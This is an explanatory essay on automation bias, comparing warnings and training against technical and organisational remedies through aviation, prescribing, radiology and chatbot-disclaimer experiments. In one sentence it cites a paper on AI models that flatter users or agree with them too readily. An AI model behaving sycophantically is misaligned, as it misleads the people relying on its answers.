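# Whether Awareness Is Enough to Counter Automation Bias, Compared with Organisational and Technical Measures

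## What automation bias is and what counts as a remedy

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. It arises with decision aids, which are automated systems, including AI models, that alert, diagnose or recommend while a person decides. Examples include cockpit warning systems, prescribing software, programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, and car navigation apps. Most decision aids are right most of the time, and people usually do better with them than without. The bias shows when the aid is wrong and the person follows it despite having access to better information.

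Research on the bias began in aviation. In an early simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1992), an automated checklist displayed a wrong instruction during an engine fire, to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. An obvious response is to tell people about the tendency, and the EU AI Act names awareness of it in its rules on human oversight. Whether awareness is enough depends on what the bias consists of, how researchers detect it, and what "enough" means.

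### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

Suppose a driver follows a navigation app into a street that has recently become one-way, despite a no-entry sign at the corner. This is a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation from a decision aid. Later the route passes under a low bridge, and the app gives no alert. The driver has a roof box but doesn't register the height warning, having come to expect hazards to appear on the screen. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

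*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, used the same two categories. Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both a driver who never looks at the sign and one who reads it but follows the app anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case "weak" automation bias and the second "strong". A reminder to look at the signs might well correct the first driver's error, but it is less obvious how it would help the second, who read the sign and concluded that the app must be right.

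In both cases the contrary evidence has to be accessible. Had the no-entry sign been missing, the app would have misled the driver, but this would not have been automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort, so they exclude errors by people with an unreasonable workload. This exclusion makes sense for judging blame, which is their interest, but it is awkward for comparing remedies because employers can change workload. A comparison of remedies does better to count every error the aid caused, regardless of blame.

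Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) found that researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and used the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still somewhat useful. A driver who follows a navigation app without reading road signs is complacent on every street, including the many where the app is right, but this causes an error only where the app is wrong. A driver who reads a sign and disregards it has checked, so that mistake is not complacency.

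### Why people rely too heavily on decision aids

One explanation is that people are saving mental effort. Psychologists call someone who gives a decision no more thought than it seems to need a "cognitive miser". The output of a decision aid is a good rule of thumb because it is usually right and takes little effort to use, whereas looking up a drug or reading four gauges takes time. Consistent with this explanation, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less with a decision aid than without one. When the aid was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

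Another explanation is trust in the aid's superior ability. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), whose work Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, asked people to predict how an automated aid and a human assistant would perform, and most expected the aid to do much better. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the label alone in a game where players decide whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated when they received no advice and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. Deferring to an aid that is better than oneself can be sensible, so trust is excessive only when it is greater than the aid's performance justifies.

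The third explanation is shared responsibility. A person working with an aid may come to feel that part of the job belongs to it, much as people tend to put in less effort when they work in a group. In one of Skitka's experiments, participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These figures come from 39 people who filled in a questionnaire after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done. The questionnaire results also conflict with a simple version of the trust account, because participants followed the aid into error even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%.

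### How researchers measure the bias

Experimenters usually measure automation bias by building wrong outputs into an aid and counting how often people follow them. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestion was right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Because the comparison is with right suggestions rather than unaided reading, the drop in accuracy reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

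Separating automation bias from ordinary error requires a group, or a set of cases, with no aid. Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced the events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Without the unaided group, a sceptic could have attributed the misses to ordinary inattention. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. These commission errors had no such baseline in this task, because the unaided students received no directives.

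In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students nine patient scenarios each. Every scenario contained one drug that the patient should not receive. The software gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios, which provided a baseline for both errors. It correctly flagged the dangerous drug in another third, and in the rest it missed that drug and flagged a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a reference work.

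| Share of scenarios | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without the software, students still missed the dangerous drug in nearly half the scenarios. The wrong aid therefore caused only about 29 percentage points of the 77.8% error rate seen with it. For withheld drugs, it caused far more, about 57 points. Most experiments find smaller effects than these. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled the controlled trials then available and found that people were 26% more likely to decide wrongly with wrong advice than with none (about 54% of decisions against 42%).

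In another design, participants judge each case alone, then again after seeing the advice, and researchers count how often wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. In the studies that Goddard reviewed, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a rate of about 7% when 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model.

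These percentages look small partly because they include cases where a reversal was impossible. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners answered 520 prescribing cases, and reversals occurred in 5.2% of them. A reversal was possible only when the doctor's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong in 30% of the cases, and the first answer was right about half the time. Roughly a third of the cases where a reversal was possible ended in one.

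When the judgement is a number, researchers can also compute the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the expert, whether for better or worse. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. A high weight is evidence of bias only if there is also evidence that the advice was wrong.

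### Awareness and the other remedies

"Awareness" covers two states of mind that are easily confused. General awareness is knowing that the aid can fail, or that people tend to over-rely on such aids. Case-specific awareness is suspecting that a particular output may be wrong. Most drivers have general awareness because they have heard of people who followed a navigation app into a river. To avoid the error, the driver at the one-way street would need to doubt this particular turn in time to look up at the sign. A warning given in advance can directly supply only general awareness. It prevents an error only if it leads the person to verify the output, which means checking it against independent information before acting on it, and then to base the decision on the result of that check.

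Training goes beyond telling people about the bias, and may include practice in verification or first-hand experience of the aid's failures. Technical measures change the system or its interface, for instance by adding a confidence signal or showing the advice only after the person has made a first judgement. Organisational measures change the work around the system, such as who answers for a decision, how many cases each person handles, and whether a junior employee may overrule the software.

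Other authors group remedies differently. Goddard divides them into implementation, which includes both training and accountability, and design. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI tools that preselect job applicants, separates organisational from technological factors and concludes that both need attention. Organisational measures also deserve their own category because people may rely on software they already doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of software that predicts reoffending, yet preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not regard this as automation bias, but it looks the same from the outside, and these judges and lawyers would learn nothing new from being told that the software can fail.

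The groups overlap. Suppose the navigation app marks a stretch of its route in grey wherever the map data is more than five years old. The marking changes the interface, as a technical measure does, but it works by producing case-specific awareness. If it succeeds, advocates of awareness and advocates of better design could both cite it as support for their approach. Classifying remedies by what somebody changes, rather than by the effect on the user's mind, resolves the overlap, and the grey marking then counts as technical. Awareness as a remedy in its own right means informing people without changing the aid or the work around it.

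### When awareness would be enough

Awareness might help counter automation bias, be necessary to counter it, or be sufficient on its own. These are three different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

To show that awareness helps, a researcher needs to compare an informed group with a similar uninformed group using the same aid, and find fewer errors in the informed group. Awareness is necessary only if no other remedy works without it, so one interface change that prevented the errors in users who had never heard of the bias would refute that claim. Whether awareness is sufficient depends on the errors that remain once people are informed. Lyell and colleagues told all their students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check with the drug reference, but the students still made errors at the rates shown in the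 table. The warning was therefore not sufficient for that task. It is impossible to tell whether it helped, because every group received it.

A remedy is sufficient if, on its own, it reduces the errors caused by the aid to a level acceptable for the task. The errors caused by the aid are those beyond what people would make without it on the same cases. The acceptable level depends on the stakes. A wrong turn may delay a driver by five minutes, while one of the nine prescribing errors in the experiment was potentially lethal. A warning that halved the aid's effect there would be a real help, but students would still miss the dangerous drug in about 14 more scenarios per hundred than they would with no software.

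The reduction must also not come from over-rejection, which means discarding correct output. Researchers call persistent over-rejection algorithm aversion. People can eliminate commission errors by ignoring the aid, but they then lose the benefit of its correct advice. In the prescribing experiment, that loss would be large. If we count only missed dangerous drugs, the software would have to be wrong in more than half of all scenarios before the students did better without it. A trial of a warning therefore has to report how people responded to both correct and incorrect advice.

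## Why knowing about the bias may fail to prevent it

For a warning about automation bias to improve a decision, the person must remember it when an output appears, suspect that this output may be wrong, check it against independent information, judge the result correctly, and act on that judgement. If any step fails, the error goes uncorrected. A warning helps mainly with the early steps. The later ones depend on time, skill and authority, which is the main reason to regard awareness as only one influence among several.

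### Remembering the warning and suspecting an output

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that the people who oversee an AI system be able "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. Remaining aware is harder than becoming aware because a good decision aid is seldom wrong. A nurse who is warned about over-reliance on Monday may see two hundred correct alerts before the first wrong one, and each correct alert makes the warning seem less relevant.

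Even someone who always remembers the warning needs a way to tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist knows that the prescribing software is wrong in 5% of cases. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the wrong outputs from the right ones, the pharmacist should be 95% confident in each of them. To doubt one output more than another, the pharmacist has to notice a cue, such as an unusually high dose.

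AI advice may also remove doubts people would otherwise have. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Such a large drop in accuracy implies that the advice was often wrong, so the figures show what can happen with a poor aid rather than a typical one.

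People sometimes follow an aid even when they have seen it fail, which gives them more direct evidence of its unreliability than a warning would. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had noticed incorrect information on some displays but still complied with the system's classification of the aircraft as threats.

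### Checking, judging and acting

A person who suspects an output is wrong may still decide not to check it. If each check takes two minutes, checking two hundred alerts takes almost seven hours, and a warning about the bias does not give the person more time. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites an argument by Wickens and Dixon that operators may knowingly depend on an unreliable diagnostic tool to save attention for other tasks.

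The effort of correcting a suggestion matters as well as the effort of checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Time pressure makes checks worse, but it is less clear whether people also rely more on the aid. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) summarises an experiment in which pilots took longer and double-checked more when they met conflicting information. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which people relied on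 it less when time was critical. In their own experiment with pathology experts, time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Checking helps only if the person can interpret what they find. In a simulator study of 16 pilots, reported by Inside Science, the pilots were fairly good at noticing that an instrument had failed but less good at investigating the problem. A display can also look right to someone who checks it. Mosier gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which corresponds to a setting of "–33". In the mode that was active, the same setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, so a glance at the number would have confirmed what they expected to see.

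Finally, the person has to overrule the aid. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI system had made it. The teachers may have looked less closely at the AI's grades, or they may have seen the error and hesitated to change it. In some jobs, people have understandable reasons to hesitate that knowing about automation bias does not remove. Jovchevski and colleagues describe doctors who risk getting a reputation as "overprescribers", and even losing their licence, if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescribing.

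### How attention connects the causes

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an influential model of automation bias and complacency with three groups of factors. Personal factors include attitudes to technology and a general readiness to trust automation. Situational factors include workload, time limits and accountability. System factors include the aid's reliability and the kind of output it produces. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of Parasuraman and Manzey's findings, the bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when users receive no indication of confidence for each output.

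In the model, these factors influence errors through attention. For instance, a heavy workload and a highly reliable aid both lead a person to pay less attention to other sources of information. The person may stop looking at those sources, or look without taking in what they show. This usually has no consequences because the aid is usually right, and the lack of consequences strengthens the habit. When the aid fails and the person notices, trust falls and attention recovers for a while.

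A warning changes what the user believes about the aid, which is one of the personal factors. It leaves the workload and the system's design unchanged, and the warning's effect gradually weakens as the aid produces long runs of correct outputs. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also sorts the causes into users, technical design and organisations. Under both classifications, informing users addresses only part of the problem.

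Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias. Early researchers thought the bias arose mainly when people split their attention between several tasks, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that also found it in single tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms. People can give a task their full attention and still defer to the automated aid.

### Weak and strong automation bias

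In the weak form of automation bias, the user never consults the contrary evidence, either because they don't suspect an error or because they don't check for one. In the strong form, the user has seen the evidence but follows the aid anyway, because they misjudge the evidence or fail to act on it.

Alberdi and colleagues describe how the strong form can produce omission errors. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer sometimes use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Suppose a radiologist sees a moderately suspicious feature. Working alone, the radiologist would recall the patient for further tests to be safe. With the software available, the radiologist waits to see whether it marks the feature, and does not recall the patient if no mark appears. The radiologist has examined the image carefully and noticed the feature, but now requires stronger evidence before acting.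 In a case study by the same group, such software increased errors by some readers on some cases, and the effect could occur alongside mistrust of the tool.

Much of what looks like strong automation bias may be reasonable deference. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has had good experience with the aid has reason to defer to it. In the pathology experiment, experts dropped their own estimates in favour of contradictory AI advice in 67 of 560 cases, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for the experts' confidence, so many of the 38 may have been honest mistakes by people who were unsure.

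Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the user's confidence does not affect whether trust in the system is excessive. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contains too few people with this kind of income, but defers to the system because it has usually been right. This deference seems biased even though the officer was unsure about the applicant.

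This reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to distrust this rating. It is less convincing for a pathologist with no such reason, who cannot tell in advance, even after a general warning, whether changing the estimate will help. It is also unclear how common the strong form is. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on whether people who follow wrong recommendations give contrary information too little weight or simply neglect it.

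### Airline pilots and the false fire alert

A simulator study of professional pilots illustrates how people can know the right rule but fail to apply it. The study, reported by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most of the traditional dials. When the automation failed to alert them to a problem that other information revealed, the pilots made omission errors in 55% of cases. When the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine.

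Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds that the experimenters had reminded the pilots, as they prepared for the flights, that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. This reminder was more useful than a general warning because it identified what to check. In a questionnaire after the flights, the same pilots said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

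When they explained their decisions, 67% of the pilots remembered signs confirming a fire, though those signs had been absent. Mosier calls this a "phantom memory" and attributes it to experience, which can lead people to see what they expect. It is therefore hard to say whether these pilots had the weak or the strong form of the bias, since some may never have looked at the other indicators, while others may have looked and misread them.

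Phantom memories are a particular problem for awareness. A pilot who remembers confirming the fire will believe they followed the advice to verify alerts, and will see no reason to behave differently next time. For the same reason, asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out if a warning worked.

The study cannot show whether the reminder helped, because no comparison group flew without it. The 100% error rate also comes from a single event, an engine fire, which is an emergency where a quick response may seem the cautious choice. The rate might be lower for a routine alert. But the pilots' answers afterwards rule out ignorance of the correct procedure as the explanation.

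### The bias blind spot

Another possible obstacle is that people accept that a bias exists but assume it mainly affects others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Bias blind spot* describes one way to measure this. People rate how strongly they exhibit each of 14 biases, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how strongly the average American does. The score is the average difference between the two ratings, so someone who answers 3 for themselves and 5 for the average American on every item scores 2.

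*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that found the bias blind spot in children as well as adults. *Researchers find everyone has a bias blind spot* (2015), a news release on the development of a scale to measure it, reports that intelligence offers no protection. It also reports that believing oneself less biased than one's peers impaired judgements about whether advice is useful, which users of a decision aid have to make.

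Professional experience does not seem to remove the blind spot. Palo Alto University's *Cognitive bias* summarises a survey of 1,099 mental health professionals who carry out evaluations for courts. Most were concerned about bias but wrongly believed that willpower alone could reduce it, and the survey also found evidence of a blind spot. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, a property's listing price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

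The blind spot appears to be untested for automation bias. The closest evidence is research described by Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, in which the users who knew most about AI overestimated their own performance with it the most. But overestimating one's own performance is different from believing that other people rely too much on AI. The blind spot may also be smaller for automation bias than for other biases, because admitting to trusting a usually reliable computer is less embarrassing than admitting to prejudice or self-interest.

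If the blind spot extends to automation bias, a user could fully agree with a warning and still not apply it to the output on the screen. A similar effect may explain the result in the title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a paper on AI models that flatter users or agree with them too readily.

### A worked example

A warning can have limited effect because the user must still check a suspect output and judge it correctly. In an invented example, an aid produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The user has a 0.4 probability of suspecting a wrong output, a 0.5 probability of checking it once suspected, and a 0.8 probability of judging it correctly once checked. The probability of catching a wrong output is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.16, so the user catches 8 of the 50 on average.

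If a warning raises the probability that the user suspects a wrong output to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the user catches 12 errors, 50% more than before. Even if the user suspected every wrong output, they would catch only 20, because they would still check only half of them and misjudge a fifth of those they checked.

| Situation | Suspects | Checks | Judges correctly | Errors caught out of 50 |
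|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Warning raises suspicion | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Perfect suspicion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| No warning, but the user checks every suspected output | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Warning raises suspicion and checking | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 18 |

A warning may also make the user reject more of the 950 correct outputs. If the rejection rate rises from 1% to 2%, the user catches 4 more errors but rejects 9.5 more correct outputs. The warning is then worthwhile only if missing an error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. This is likely for a potentially lethal prescription, but not for a program that sorts customer emails.

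The calculation uses invented numbers and several simplifying assumptions. It includes remembering the warning in the probability of suspicion. It assumes that a user who judges a check correctly always acts on it, and that all wrong outputs are equally easy to catch, although in practice some are obvious and others are almost undetectable. It also assumes that the user never catches an error without first suspecting it. This last assumption would be unnecessary if the user had to verify every output. A user who followed that rule and still judged 80% of the checks correctly would catch 40 errors, but would have to make 1,000 checks.

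The most doubtful assumption is that a warning affects only suspicion. Someone who takes the bias seriously might also check more often and interpret the results more carefully. The pilot study offers some support for this, since pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. However, these pilots may have been more careful to begin with, and the experimenters' attempt to increase accountability had no significant effect on performance.

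If a warning raised the probability of suspicion to 0.6 and of checking to 0.75, the user would catch 18 errors, more than twice as many as without it. The objection therefore matters to how much awareness could help, but less to whether awareness is enough, since the user would still miss 32 errors. To catch 45 of the 50, the user would need a probability of about 0.97 at each of the three steps.

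An improvement in one step could also weaken another. A user who suspects more outputs has more to check in the same working day, and so might check a smaller share of them. If the probability of checking fell from one half to one third as the probability of suspicion rose to 0.6, the user would catch 8 errors, the same as before the warning.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, reports almost no association between background in AI and automation bias (regression coefficient 0.009, standard error 0.015). This is only indirect evidence that knowing about the bias may fail to prevent it, because a person can know a lot about machine learning without ever having heard of automation bias.

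The case for awareness is stronger for experts doing their usual work. Of the experiments reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the four that found no automation bias all gave domain experts realistic tasks, and three others of this kind found only weak evidence of it. Such people may already be good at checking and judging. If their probabilities of checking and of judging correctly were both 0.9, raising the probability of suspicion from 0.4 to 0.9 would increase the errors caught from about 16 to about 36. A warning could then be very effective if it produced suspicion at the right moment. But the airline pilots were also experts at a familiar task, and a reminder of what to check was not enough to make them doubt the false alert.

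## What happens when people are told about the bias

The airline pilots who faced the false fire alert had heard a reminder of what to check, but no comparison group flew without the reminder. Skitka's NASA report describes experiments with students that come closer to showing the effect of such information. More recent experiments test the short disclaimers shown beside AI chatbots' output.

### Telling people that the aid can fail

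In the flight task with 80 students, Skitka told the 40 who had the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. All 40 remembered that these instruments were accurate, and 37 remembered that the aid was not fully reliable. The other three called it 100% reliable, but their numerical estimates still allowed for some failures.

These students had general awareness and, if anything, underestimated the aid's reliability. They still missed many of the events it failed to announce and followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed every one. Checking would have taken only a glance, because the gauges and the map were on the same screen as the aid's messages. However, the students were also busy using a joystick to keep a moving target centred.

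Skitka's report is contradictory on whether the students who doubted the aid most made the fewest errors. In its table, students who estimated a higher failure rate made fewer errors, but according to its text, those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest. The correlation therefore can't support a claim in either direction.

Every student with the aid received the same information, so the experiment does not measure how much the information helped. A group that believed the aid was infallible might have done even worse. But knowing that the aid could fail was clearly not enough on this task. Ignoring the aid would not have been a good solution either, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

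A later experiment in the same report suggests that many of the students who followed an aid they distrusted never looked at the better information on the same screen. In this experiment, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, and with the nearest airport either close or far away.

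Skitka scored each decision +1 if it followed the computer and –1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose the more reliable source, and split about evenly when both were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong directives mainly because they don't consult other information, not because they consult it and then discount it. This corresponds to the weak form of automation bias, and it suggests that awareness could help, because people who aren't checking other information might be persuaded to check it. Skitka thought a real tendency to discount other information would have been very difficult to correct.

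This experiment made the task easy for the students, though. It showed them both readings and their reliabilities, so they did not have to remember to check, and they were not flying at the same time. Individual results also varied around the average, with some students leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

In two similar experiments, about a car and a nuclear power plant, the computer and the gauges sometimes conflicted over whether to act or do nothing. Students then leaned towards acting if it carried little risk or if doing nothing could be disastrous, whichever source indicated action. Since alerts usually call for action, some of what looks like deference to an aid may be a preference for acting, which a warning about automation would not address.

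### Teaching the bias by name

The most direct test of awareness in Skitka's report is an experiment with 144 students, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published as a journal article. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The task resembled the earlier one, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Beyond that, the experimenters gave three different kinds of instruction:

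- The usual instructions said that students *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments.
- The stricter instructions said that they *must* check every directive.
- The bias training also said that they must check every directive. In addition, it explained that people tend to over-rely on decision aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid them, for instance by watching the instruments even when the aid announced nothing.

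| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Bias training | 2.59 | 43% |

Bias training reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. This is strong evidence that awareness can help, because the groups did the same task with the same aid, and the experimenters recorded what the students did instead of asking whether they had been careful. The training was only a short explanation before the task.

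Every student knew that the aid could fail, and those who knew only this followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong directives. Students who also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids did better. Telling users that a system can fail may therefore be a poor substitute for explaining the mistakes people make when they use it.

It is less certain that knowing about the bias caused the improvement, because the training also included an order to check every directive. The fairest comparison is with the students who received the same order without the explanation. The trained students followed 0.72 fewer wrong directives than this group, a difference Skitka reports as significant. But if the 96 individuals and pairs were evenly divided between the three kinds of instruction, the standard deviations in the report imply a standard error of nearly 0.5 for this difference. The difference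 of 1.25 between the trained students and those given the usual instructions is much more certain, at about three times its standard error. Even the comparison with students given the same order does not isolate the effect of awareness, because only the trained students heard how the errors arise and how to prevent them.

The participants were students who had just learned the task, and they performed it immediately after the training, over four short simulated flights. The warning's effect might fade over months of correct alerts. Skitka's analysis also covers only the occasions when the aid failed, so some of the improvement could have come from students ignoring more of the aid's directives, including correct ones.

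#### Omission errors

The training had no significant effect on omission errors. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and 51% missed at least one. A likely reason is that nothing appears on the screen when the aid fails to announce an event, whereas a wrong directive is visible and can prompt the student to check. To catch the unannounced events, students had to keep scanning the instruments throughout every flight, as the training had told them to do.

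Warning people about automation bias has limited use with many real decision aids. A doctor who has learned about the bias may question a strange alert from prescribing software, but has no similar prompt to question a dangerous prescription that triggers no alert.

#### The "Verify" prompt and the second person

Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the aid. The prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared closer to the moment of decision than training did, but it accompanied correct and wrong directives alike, so it gave no reason to doubt any particular one. It also could not help with omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive.

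Working in pairs had no significant effect either. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments. One also flew and pressed the buttons, while the other worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka cites another experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. The multiplication problems may also have left the second person with little attention for the instruments.

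A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying a simulator in two-person crews. Professional experience and the presence of a colleague were therefore not enough to remove it. Because all the pilots flew in pairs, the study cannot show whether a second pilot reduced the bias.

### Why "reduced" and "not prevented" can both be true

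Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to conflict with the student experiment, in which bias training reduced commission errors by a third.

If "prevented" means eliminated, there is no conflict. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. They followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, with a standard deviation of 1.72, so at least two-thirds of the trained individuals and pairs must have followed at least one. The errors were therefore not confined to a few people. If the test is whether training is a sufficient remedy, Parasuraman and Manzey were right about this training, unless following two in five wrong recommendations is acceptable for the task.

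If the sentence means that training and instructions make no difference, the student experiment contradicts it. This stronger reading matters because it would justify employers in not teaching people about the bias. Skitka called the experiment's results for explicit training preliminary but encouraging, and recommended more research.

The word "cannot" is also too strong, because a review of existing studies can show only that the instructions researchers have tried did not prevent the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey were more careful about complacency, which they said "cannot be overcome with simple practice". That wording does not rule out other kinds of practice, such as training in which people experience the aid's failures instead of only hearing about them.

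Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, similarly note that telling users about a system's errors may lead them to check its suggestions more, but that earlier studies had not clearly shown that this protects decisions from incorrect advice.

### Disclaimers on AI output

The most common warnings today are short notices that an AI system can make mistakes. They are easy to add, but Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. A disclaimer could also reduce reliance on wrong answers only by making people reject too many correct ones.

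In one randomised trial, a disclaimer had no measurable effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

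This does not prove that disclaimers are useless. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so there was little reliance left for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a switch. Nor can the trial show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad, because Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

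Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They recruited 400 people online to answer difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from an AI model and answered again. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. The table below compares this group with people who saw the same kind of advice without the disclaimer. It includes only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. "Bad advice" means advice that would not have improved that answer.

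| Task and measure of reliance | Followed good advice: no disclaimer | Followed good advice: disclaimer | Followed bad advice: no disclaimer | Followed bad advice: disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions: switched to the AI's answer | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Jar: moved more than halfway to the AI's estimate | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Jar: adopted the AI's estimate almost entirely | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

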